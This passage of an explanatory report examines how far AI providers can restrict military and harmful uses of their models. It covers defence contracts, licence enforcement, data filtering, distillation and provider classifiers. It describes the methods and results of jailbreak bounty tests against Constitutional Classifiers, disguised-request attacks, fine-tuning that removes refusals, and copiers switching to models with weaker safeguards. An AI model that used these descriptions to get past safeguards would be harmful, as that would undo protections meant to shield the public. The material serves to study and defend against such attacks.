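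The cloud-only argument fails if a model can write some working guidance software. OpenAI did not take part in the tests, but its models also write software, and that software can run outside the data centre. The contract might not prevent this either. It forbids using the AI system to "independently direct" certain weapons, but a military engineer could argue that the model isn't directing a weapon that runs a program the model wrote earlier.

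### What the provider gains from the link

Even if the argument fails, the cloud requirement can make some weapons less useful. An enemy that jams the data link before a cloud model has chosen a target can stop the attack. According to Anthropic, jamming is common enough that militaries want drones to complete the last few hundred metres on their own. A force that expects heavy jamming will therefore want target selection on board as well, but OpenAI's rule denies it a powerful model for this. The rule protects much less where the link is good, for example against an opponent with no jamming equipment.

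The link also lets the provider stop the service. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* notes that cloud networks may be able to run automated decisions, but are also easier to control or cut off if something goes wrong. If OpenAI discovers a breach, it can terminate the contract and cut off access to its models, but guidance software that the military has already copied will keep working.

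The Pentagon said it feared Anthropic's ability to switch off its model. Michael's memo described a hostile company that might do so during a war. According to the district court, the government has since conceded that Claude is technically no riskier than any other model whose workings are hard to inspect, and bases its case on distrust of Anthropic. The government accepted an arrangement with OpenAI that gives OpenAI more technical control than Anthropic had. A military that depends on a model its supplier can switch off has reason to keep a second supplier ready, which would also make a threat to withdraw less effective.

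OpenAI can also see the requests. A customer who sent aerial pictures every few seconds and asked which vehicle to follow would produce a distinctive pattern, and OpenAI could update its classifiers to detect it. Requests for guidance software are harder to judge because civilian drones need similar programs. Anthropic introduced classifiers for weapons development after finding such misuse of Claude, and expects them to make mistakes because legitimate requests can look similar.

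What the model refuses also matters. OpenAI says it will not give the Pentagon models with the "guardrails off". But The Intercept obtained a contract document that describes "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase.

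The later contract for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out its text, so outsiders cannot check what it requires. A low refusal rate would not necessarily breach OpenAI's red lines, since soldiers have many legitimate questions that public models refuse to answer. But preventing prohibited uses would then depend more on the classifiers and the contract.

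### Whether a person reviewed the strike

The contract's limit on weapons applies only where another rule requires human control. The main such rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Transformer notes that the directive covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and prohibits neither.

The directive applies this standard to a weapon's design and does not require a person to approve every strike. A commander might exercise judgement by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, then let the weapon select individual vehicles. If the Pentagon considers this appropriate for a particular weapon, the directive may not require any further human control, and OpenAI's contractual limit might never apply. Warren asked Hegseth how the department decides what level of human judgement is appropriate, and whether AI helps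 select targets at any stage.

The directive also requires testing. The contract, as OpenAI quotes it, says that any AI in these weapons must undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" under realistic conditions before the military deploys it. This requirement could keep an unreliable model out of a weapon for some time, but it doesn't exclude a model that passes the tests.

OpenAI says that rewriting the directive would not weaken the contract, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing. In the passage OpenAI has published, the sentence about testing cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence about human control mentions "Department policy" without a date. Another part of the contract may settle the matter, but the Pentagon could argue from the published text that a later policy applies.

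Even if a stricter rule required a person to approve every strike, OpenAI's classifiers would still have trouble checking compliance. They examine the model's inputs and outputs, while the review takes place afterwards on the military's own systems. If the model proposes a target and is asked a minute later to assess the damage, OpenAI's record would be the same whether an officer had studied the target carefully or a program had approved it automatically.

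OpenAI could require the military to send back a record of each approval. But a program could produce that record, and even a genuine one shows only that somebody pressed a button. An officer who approves 120 targets in an hour has 30 seconds for each. Whether the officer is exercising judgement depends on what they knew and could check in that time, and a classifier has no access to that information.

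The Verge's source, quoted by Transformer, also thought that classifiers could not confirm that a human review had taken place. The source added that OpenAI would not be allowed to use its classifiers to block an action the government had decided was legal. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety software. Both statements could be true if OpenAI can choose which software to run but has agreed not to block lawful requests. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is the case without seeing the full contract.

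OpenAI's engineers may be a better safeguard against autonomous weapons than its classifiers, because an engineer who helps the military connect the model to other systems could learn that one of them controls a weapon and that nobody has to approve its targets. OpenAI has not said how much of these systems its staff can inspect, or what they can do if they object. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the company does not "get to make operational decisions" about how the Pentagon uses its technology.

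### What Anthropic could see

OpenAI criticised other companies for relying mainly on usage policies in their national security work. Anthropic's own evidence in court supports this criticism in Claude's case. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the April filing behind Axios's "kill switch" report, Anthropic concedes that it can neither enforce its usage policy on the military nor directly see how the military uses Claude.

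Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each request a risk score, according to the district court. But Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block a request or affect the model's answer. The monitor could help the military check its own staff, but it does not help Anthropic find out whether the military has broken the rules.

To rebut the charge that it might sabotage military systems, Anthropic pointed out that a deployed model does not change on its own and that the company cannot alter it remotely. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before use. The district court found no evidence to the contrary. This also means that Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare depended on the customer's willingness to obey it. Anthropic could still train refusals into a new version, but the Pentagon could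 discover them in testing and reject that version.

The military's use of Claude was even harder to track because Anthropic supplied the model partly through other companies' platforms, including Palantir's Maven, which had stopped using Claude by September. On such a platform, the contractor's software sends the requests, and the terms of use are in Anthropic's contract with that company. Anthropic would not know that a soldier had asked a question, and the soldier might not know which model produced the answer.

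A supplier in this position can learn more by asking the contractor, but the Pentagon used a question of this kind against Anthropic. Michael's memo complained that during active military operations, the company's leaders had questioned a use of Claude that their terms permitted. Michael later explained that an Anthropic executive had made a comment to an operational software vendor. The district court found nothing in the record to show whether the executive was worried about the law, ethics or Claude's ability to do the job. It also found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object.

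A commander may reasonably worry about a supplier that questions an operation in progress. But a supplier that cannot see the requests and should not ask about them will usually learn of a breach only if the military, the contractor or a journalist reveals it.

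## When the user holds or copies the model

A supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its model can still train the next version to refuse prohibited requests. A developer that publishes the weights loses even this influence, because users can keep the version they already have. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company running a closed model can correct a flaw for every user at once, but users of an open-weight model don't have to install updates.

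### What the holder of the weights controls

Someone who holds a copy of a model controls every check on it. They can also train away its refusals for a small fraction of what the model cost to create, because the developer has already paid for its abilities and the holder only has to change what the model will do with them. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of creating a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

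This freedom is valuable to people who would never misuse it. A clinic can adapt a model to medical notes and run it on its own computers, so patients' records never leave the building. Speakers of a language that no company finds profitable to support can train a model to handle it. But running a model privately also hides forbidden uses from the developer.

People can also obtain a model's weights without the developer's consent. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of model weights being stolen, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. A stolen model would usually be more capable than the open ones, and the thief would have no licence restricting its use.

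One early test of a licence involved Meta's Llama. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for processing military intelligence. They had trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a tiny fraction of the data used to train a model from scratch. Reuters could not confirm how capable the tool was.

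Meta's terms prohibited military use and espionage, and the company replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. It could do little else, because ending the licence would not have deleted the researchers' copy. The evidence came from a paper the researchers had written, so a group that published nothing would probably have escaped notice.

### Whether a court would enforce the terms

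In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) doubt that a developer would win a lawsuit over such a breach, even if an American court had jurisdiction over the defendant.

Their first doubt concerns copyright. A copyright licence permits something the law otherwise reserves for the owner, such as copying a book. If the developer owns no copyright in the weights, the user needs no permission to copy them and doesn't infringe copyright by ignoring the terms. Weights are numbers calculated by a training program, and a court might regard them as a purely functional procedure, which copyright does not protect. The developer's claim to a model's answers is weaker still, because US copyright requires a human author and most companies say they don't own the answers. Henderson and Lemley compare such terms to a dictionary publisher forbidding readers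 to use the words they look up. According to Chae and colleagues, no court has settled the question for weights.

A contract does not depend on copyright, but it needs agreement. Chae and colleagues note that US courts are generally sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, if users had no reason to notice them. Someone who gets the weights from a friend or another site may never have seen the terms. A customer's promise to the provider also does not normally bind someone else who receives the model's answers.

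Even a valid agreement may be unenforceable because of preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that would recreate the rights it governs. Contract law is state law in the US, so if Congress has left some material free for anyone to copy, a company may not be able to restrict copying by contract. Federal appeals courts disagree about how far this rule goes. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to fare worse than bans on harmful uses, and they find that federal laws on computer intrusion and digital locks give developers only limited help.

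When Henderson and Lemley published in June 2025, no developer had asked a court for damages or an injunction over a breach of these terms. Developers had enforced them only by suspending some accounts. Henderson and Lemley suspect that developers don't sue because they might lose, but other explanations are plausible. Many of the worst offenders are anonymous or abroad, and a company that sells to millions of people may not want to be known for suing users.

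Later disputes have not settled the matter. The lawsuits between Anthropic and the Pentagon concern the government's blacklisting of the company, not a claim that the military broke the usage policy. In September 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of copying its models, but it listed only technical and administrative countermeasures, such as blocking requests and closing accounts.

Chae and colleagues accept much of the legal criticism but conclude that developers should write better licences. Of the 500 popular models they examined, 61.4% have standard permissive open-source licences. One of the most common, Apache 2.0, grants such broad rights that a separate usage policy has little legal power to restrict them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, does not allow a licence to exclude any field of activity. Chae and colleagues therefore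 propose licences designed for AI models that include use prohibitions in standard wording. This would remove the contradiction between the licence and the usage policy and give users clearer notice, but it could not create a copyright that the law does not recognise.

Terms can also work without a lawsuit. A company with lawyers and investors may avoid building a product that breaches a licence, and a provider can close an account without proving a breach in court. These pressures mainly affect people who have something to lose or who need the provider's service, and the ChatBIT researchers were in neither position.

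Henderson and Lemley would rather legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. They argue that private terms discourage honest research, restrict competition and give companies something close to ownership of material that nobody should own. They concede that without enforceable terms, developers have fewer tools against harmful misuse. A statute applies whether or not anyone agrees to it, but authorities would still have trouble finding out what someone does with a private copy. An American or European statute would also have done little about a military institute in China.

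### Training meant to survive further training

A developer cannot stop the holder from training a model further, so some researchers try to develop tamper-resistant training, which would keep the model unable or unwilling to help with a dangerous task even after someone retrains it. As Henderson and Lemley acknowledge, a holder with unlimited resources could always overcome this resistance, so the practical aim is to increase the resources needed.

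One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of a dangerous topic and leaves the rest intact. Another, latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal processing during training so that the model learns to behave safely despite the disturbance.

These safeguards have done poorly in durability tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work and reports that researchers could consistently undo them within several hundred training steps or fewer. A step is one small adjustment of the weights, and training a model from scratch takes many thousands. In the paper's own experiments, circuit breaking quickly lost its effect even when the further training used harmless encyclopedia articles. The clinic that adapts a model to medical notes could therefore remove a safeguard unintentionally.

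A likely explanation is that such methods come too late. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier study which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves the abilities intact. Further training only has to remove the wrapper.

OpenAI has reported a better result for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI used some of the available protective techniques, then retrained the models to be as dangerous as it could make them, and they still did not reach the levels of ability it classes as high. This may reflect the models' limited initial ability more than the durability of the protection. A more capable model with the same protection could reach those levels.

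### Leaving the knowledge out

A more thorough approach is to restrict the model's capabilities by never teaching it the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Some models learned from all the text and others from a version without documents related to biological weapons.

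The researchers first searched each document for words from a list of suspicious terms. More than 90% of documents contained at most one and went directly into the training data. One version of the filter removed all the others, which contained two or more. Another version used a classifier to check the flagged documents meant for the final stage of training and restored those that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

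The researchers then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless to publish. Many of the original questions were easy to guess, and always choosing the longest of the four options gave a score of 46%. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version of the test, which did not show the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. On general knowledge and common sense, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

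The filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models whose safeguards were added after training. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on texts about the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the models still showed little knowledge of it.

| Test | Safeguard added after training | Filtered training data |
|---|---|---|
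| Further training on unrelated text | Fails quickly | Holds |
| Further training on the dangerous subject | Fails early | Holds for up to 10,000 steps |
| The missing facts appear in the prompt | Holds | Fails |
| Further training and facts in the prompt together | Fails | Fails |

The third row shows the main weakness of filtering, which is that a model can still use facts it never learned if they are supplied to it. When the researchers gave filtered models 1,000 questions together with passages that contained the answers, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but not when the researchers combined the passages with further training. A model connected to a search engine can also find missing facts if they are on the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that people could then find the facts themselves, so the model adds less. That is true of a single fact, but less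 so when a model can combine hundreds of documents that a novice would not understand.

For a closed model, the same weakness can be useful. A provider could keep the dangerous knowledge in a separate database and connect the model to it only for vetted researchers, so everyone else would get a model that lacks the knowledge. This would combine a capability restriction with an access restriction, and a vaccine laboratory with access would lose little.

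Ten thousand steps is also not very many. The retraining took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to do this would have the resources to continue. They think good training material would be harder to obtain. The collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection would require rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how much such material a determined group would need.

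The experiment used small models that were not trained to hold a conversation, and it tested recall of facts, not laboratory work. Filtering also seems to suit some prohibitions much better than others. Other researchers found that removing insulting or otherwise harmful text from training data sometimes left models less resistant to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness can emerge without any particular document.

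### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking requires both specialised knowledge and the general programming skill that developers want their models to have. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried to give Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models, only the programming skill. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training text and from the practice tasks used later in training, but kept ordinary coding. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

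*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's test of the ability to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open-weight model) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model could not solve, from 9.5% to 19%. But it took away only 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points, about a sixth, that the new model would otherwise have gained over its predecessor. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. Much of the skill needed for hacking apparently comes with being good at programming.

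Giving the model facts to read could reduce the effect further. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says the model can take in one million tokens at a time, or roughly 750,000 English words. Nobody has published a test of how much of the lost ability returns when the model has reference material to read, but the biology experiments suggest some would.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since compared the model with Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos 5. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two did about equally well at attacking three new simulated networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to reach this level. Moonshot can still say that it did not extend the absolute frontier, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June and has stronger models now. That is a weak standard for an open-weight release, because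 a model can stay behind the best closed system and still give anyone who downloads it an ability that previously required a provider's permission.

Moonshot also argues that open weights help defenders, since more organisations can check their own software, including old systems that nobody else examines. This benefits a town council or small hospital that cannot pay for a security firm, but only if someone fixes the flaws the model finds, whereas an attacker can use a flaw immediately.

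### Copying a model through its answers

A developer that keeps its model's weights secret can still lose control of the model's abilities through distillation, because others can record the model's answers and train another model on them. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when another company does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission.

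A single request rarely reveals distillation, since a question about a programming error may come from someone who only wants to fix the program. The volume of requests reveals a campaign, and the copiers Anthropic describes spread their requests over thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September 2026 report names seven Chinese companies and counts the exchanges (a request and its answer) for five of them.

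| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The exchanges total about 190 million. Because the periods differ, the table understates some companies' use relative to others'. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half of Alibaba's rate. Not every exchange produced training material directly. Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up answers it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to build the software for its own research.

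The sixth company, SenseTime, bought some of its material from traders who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic had no SenseTime account to close for those conversations, and a contract with the original user would not normally bind the buyer. The seventh, MiniMax, set up a separate company that sold access to American models. Anthropic believes MiniMax did this to collect the customers' exchanges with those models.

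Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from their own models. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese army, uploaded footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The customer believed the request was going to Kimi. Xiaomi replayed conversations containing the names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of users. These people had not agreed to send anything to Anthropic, and many may still not know.

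### What a copy inherits

Anthropic warns that its safeguards do not transfer to a distilled model. Its classifiers do not run on the copy, and the copier can leave refusals out of the training data. The company says its experiments show that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when few of the copied exchanges are about those fields, because general reasoning helps in every subject. It gives no figures for this effect, and because it sells closed models, it benefits if governments take distillation seriously.

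Kimi K3 may be a partial counterexample. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) scored it at 32% on a test of exploiting software flaws, the best result for an open-weight model but well below its standing in general tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained it largely on Claude's answers. Claude's classifiers block advanced cyberattack questions, so those answers would have contained little about cyberattacks. If this is right, the restriction on Claude's use also limited the abilities of the model copied from it.

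The gap did not last. Kimi K3.1 Pro is far better at hacking, although Moonshot says it removed the relevant material. The model could have improved because its general reasoning got better, as Anthropic's experiments would predict, or because it received much more training.

Safeguards on the original can at least make copying harder. Zhipu wanted answers about hacking from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model, expressly because their safeguards were weaker. The protection a provider gets from a classifier therefore depends partly on the safeguards on its competitors' models and its own older ones.

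### The dispute over Chinese progress

On 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic published its figures, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation in an advisory. The six include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web. The advisory and Anthropic's report support each other, but they may not be independent, since Anthropic says it shares what it finds with the authorities.

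It is less clear how much the copying has helped Chinese models catch up with American ones. Reuters reported in November that, according to one unnamed US official, the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

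The number of exchanges cannot settle this. It shows that the companies considered Claude's answers worth considerable effort, and Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than they collected. But a company also needs a strong model to train, skilled staff and computing power. The best evidence would come from training the same model with and without the copied answers, and only the Chinese companies could publish that comparison for their own models.

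Detecting distillation could slow Chinese laboratories considerably if it is the main cause of their gains, but less if it is one of several. Either way, honest customers would face the identity checks and restrictions introduced to stop it. Treating every gain as stolen would also be a mistake, because many researchers at these laboratories publish original work that American companies also build on.

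### Buying time for defence

Filters, licences and measures against copying all seem likely to fail eventually. Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that they can still be worthwhile if society uses the delay to prepare.

Toner notes that training the best model of the day becomes more expensive each year, while reaching any fixed level of ability becomes cheaper. A task that first needs a world-class computing centre may run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later. Bans on misuse usually concern a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known virus. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.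 Preventing an AI ability from ever spreading would require similarly intrusive surveillance, and she expects the attempt would fail anyway.

She proposes instead to treat the delay as an "adaptation buffer". It begins when experts can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when the ability is widely available. During that time, governments and companies can strengthen their defences. They could help power and water companies secure their systems against hacking. To prepare for biological threats, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to produce vaccines quickly.

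Suppose a hospital network needs 12 months to replace insecure equipment. Experts foresee a new hacking ability 3 months before a closed model has it, and an open-weight model gains it 5 months later. The hospitals have a buffer of 8 months, so they are exposed for the remaining 4. If filtering delays the open-weight model by 2 months, the exposure falls to 2 months. Better forecasting or faster replacement could achieve the same. But if the hospitals do not start the work, the delay only postpones the attack.

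The real buffer for hacking may be about this short. In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at offensive cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It thinks the gap has broadly held since. Not everyone can run such a model on the day of release, because one with about 3 trillion weights is too large for a home computer. Even at half a byte per weight, it would need 1.5 terabytes of memory, while a gaming card has a few dozen gigabytes. Criminals with money can rent large enough machines, so the model's size delays the poorest attackers most.

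If Toner is right, a restriction should be judged by how much time it gains and how much it burdens legitimate users. Moonshot's filtering could then be worthwhile even though the model is still good at hacking. A licence term that nobody enforces is harder to justify on these grounds, because it delays only people who would have obeyed it. The same reasoning supports holding back a new ability for a few months, or releasing it to progressively larger groups, which Bengio and colleagues list among the options for open-weight developers. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer extend the buffer.

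Toner does not promise that the buffer will be long enough, because several dangerous abilities could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to fixed levels of ability. She thinks keeping rivals away from the newest models is more feasible, because training one still takes enormous resources. Distillation weakens that advantage by letting a competitor reach a similar level with fewer resources.

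Her approach also needs a defence that people can build. A hospital can repair its computers and a country can store vaccines, but a journalist whose government follows her through the city's cameras has no comparable defence, and neither does someone whose classmates make nude images of them. A few months' delay does little for either of them unless a court or parliament acts in that time to stop the harm, so for such uses the buffer is mainly time to pass and enforce laws.

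Even where a technical defence exists, the people who need it may not have the tools. Until an open-weight model can find security flaws, only closed developers and those they choose to serve have models that can. A small hospital without access to those models has to wait for someone else to find its flaws, and it may not get a capable model until the day its attackers do.

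## Filters, monitoring and identity checks run by the provider

A provider that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can check each request, answer and account, and can update those checks for every user at once. Most providers combine several checks, so a user who gets past one may still fail another.

### What each layer checks

Refusal training is the safeguard inside the model. Whether the model refuses depends on the wording and stated purpose of each conversation. In one of three linked surveillance operations that Anthropic attributes to Chinese security bodies, Claude complied across many sessions and no other safeguard intervened.

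Input classifiers check requests, and output classifiers check answers. Both are separate from the model, so the provider can replace them without retraining it.

Account review happens later and covers a longer record, sometimes using monitors that connect requests from different sessions. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers from the time of GPT-4, says that when a filter repeatedly blocks the same user, the provider can mark that user as high-risk, then warn them, reduce their access or ban them.

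A provider can close an account, but the person can open another. To recognise someone who returns under a new name, the provider needs other clues, such as the network connection. Anthropic noticed that two of the three Chinese operations used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location. A shared exit point is weak evidence on its own, because many unrelated customers may use it.

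Identity checks can keep some people out from the start.

| Layer | When it acts | Proxy for the forbidden use |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | While the model answers | Wording and stated purpose |
| Input classifier | Before the answer | Content of the request |
| Output classifier | During the answer | Content of the answer so far |
| Account review | Hours to months later | Pattern of requests |
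| Ban | After a violation | Account, payment and network details |
| Identity check | Before access | Documents, employer or location |

None of these layers covers what happens after the answer leaves the provider, such as whether an officer reviewed a proposed strike.

### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic builds some of its classifiers from a list of rules in ordinary English, which it calls a constitution. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed the method mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they explain it in *Constitutional Classifiers*.

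1. The developers list forbidden and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry.
2. A language model without refusal training writes requests for each category, together with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Other programs vary these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known tricks for getting past safeguards. A language model also invents new attacks.
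4. The developers fine-tune smaller or similar-sized language models to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones. They add ordinary requests from contractors, so that the classifiers also learn what innocent use looks like.

Without the permitted list, a classifier might learn to flag all chemistry, causing needless refusals. When a new danger appears, the developers can revise the lists and generate new examples instead of waiting to collect them from real misuse.

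After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if that likelihood is too high. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears, but they may see the beginning of one that the classifier later stops.

The method suits rules about content but not rules about purpose. A list can describe instructions for purifying a nerve agent because they are dangerous whoever asks for them. But the same number-plate reader would belong on the permitted list if it were for a car park and on the forbidden list if it were for a security service.

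### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the system in different ways. The first was a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly all questions in a field. About 183 took an active part, trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons for rewards of up to $15,000.

The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. A good classifier can still fail because of errors in the software around it. One report at first seemed to succeed because a programming error let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

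The prototype was far too strict to sell, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. The researchers then built a more practical version to block requests about chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks. The classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to under 5%. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

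The low refusal rate was thus measured on a different system from the one that people spent thousands of hours attacking, so these tests don't show how well the practical version would have withstood the same people. For legitimate users, refusals also rose more on questions about chemistry than on other questions.

Partial protection can still stop someone who needs a lot of help. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues use this result to model a scientific process in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the chances are independent, someone who needs ten answers gets all of them about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰), while an expert who needs only one gets it 60% of the time. Real attackers can try again, so the calculation mainly shows that filters obstruct novices more than experts.

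### The 2026 successor

The original design checked requests and answers separately, which left a gap. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless text, and others got the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that closed much of this gap by examining the answer together with the request.

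Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under another. This difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

Examining requests and answers together made the classifiers use 50% more computation. The researchers reduced this by putting a check that needs less computation first. In the final version, this check is a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates harm from the calculations the model already makes while answering. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines both scores.

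| Design | Computing cost (original = 100) | Serious flaws found | Attack requests | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and answer checked separately | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer checked together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

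A serious flaw here is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version, no participant found a way to get such answers to all eight.

The final version clearly uses less computation, but its gain in protection is less certain because the test found only one serious flaw. At the original design's failure rate, 198,000 attack requests would have uncovered about 3.7 serious flaws, but if flaws turn up independently, there would still be a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the failure rate of the version with two classifiers, that chance would be 48%. The final version may well be stronger, but this one test is weak evidence for it.

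Rewards also do not attract every capable attacker. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. Participants in the programme had found none that answered all eight questions.

All the researchers work for Anthropic. They thank the UK's AISI, the US government's CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but do not report what those organisations found. The refusal rate for the final version comes from a month-long trial on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ended on 1 January 2026. Anthropic has since released much more capable models, and the protection and refusal rate may not apply to them.

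### New classifiers for weapons and surveillance

Anthropic announced weapons classifiers in September 2026, but it is unclear whether they also cover surveillance. According to the summary of the company's study of targeting and guidance software, the classifiers block misuse for both weapons and surveillance, but the study's conclusion mentions only weapons development. Anthropic argues that starting with an imperfect classifier and improving it is better than doing nothing, but gives no figures for how much misuse its classifiers catch or how many legitimate requests they block.

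No classifier blocked a request in the targeting tests that Vals AI published two months later, even though the tested models included recent versions of Claude. Anthropic may have designed the classifiers to detect engineering work, such as writing guidance software, rather than requests to mark soldiers in a photograph. If so, the classifiers could work as intended and still fail to cover an important part of a weapons system.

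The study also shows why requests for surveillance are harder to filter than requests about nerve agents. Anthropic asked models to estimate where people lived from a week of their Twitter posts, using an old public dataset. For 135 of the 1,697 users, or 8%, at least one of six models reliably gave a location within a kilometre of their assumed home. Most of the 135 had mentioned a street, a campus building or another named place. A classifier would have to distinguish dangerous requests to read ordinary posts from similar requests by marketers and historians.

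### Why most flagged requests can be innocent

Even an accurate filter can be wrong about most of the requests it flags. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are forbidden. Its filter catches 95% of the forbidden ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It then flags 95 forbidden requests and about 5,000 permitted ones, so only 1.9% of its flags are correct.

The provider can send the flagged requests to another check that works independently of the filter. Suppose this check confirms 90% of the forbidden requests and 1% of the permitted ones.

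| | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the filter | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Confirmed by the other check | about 85 | about 50 | 63% |

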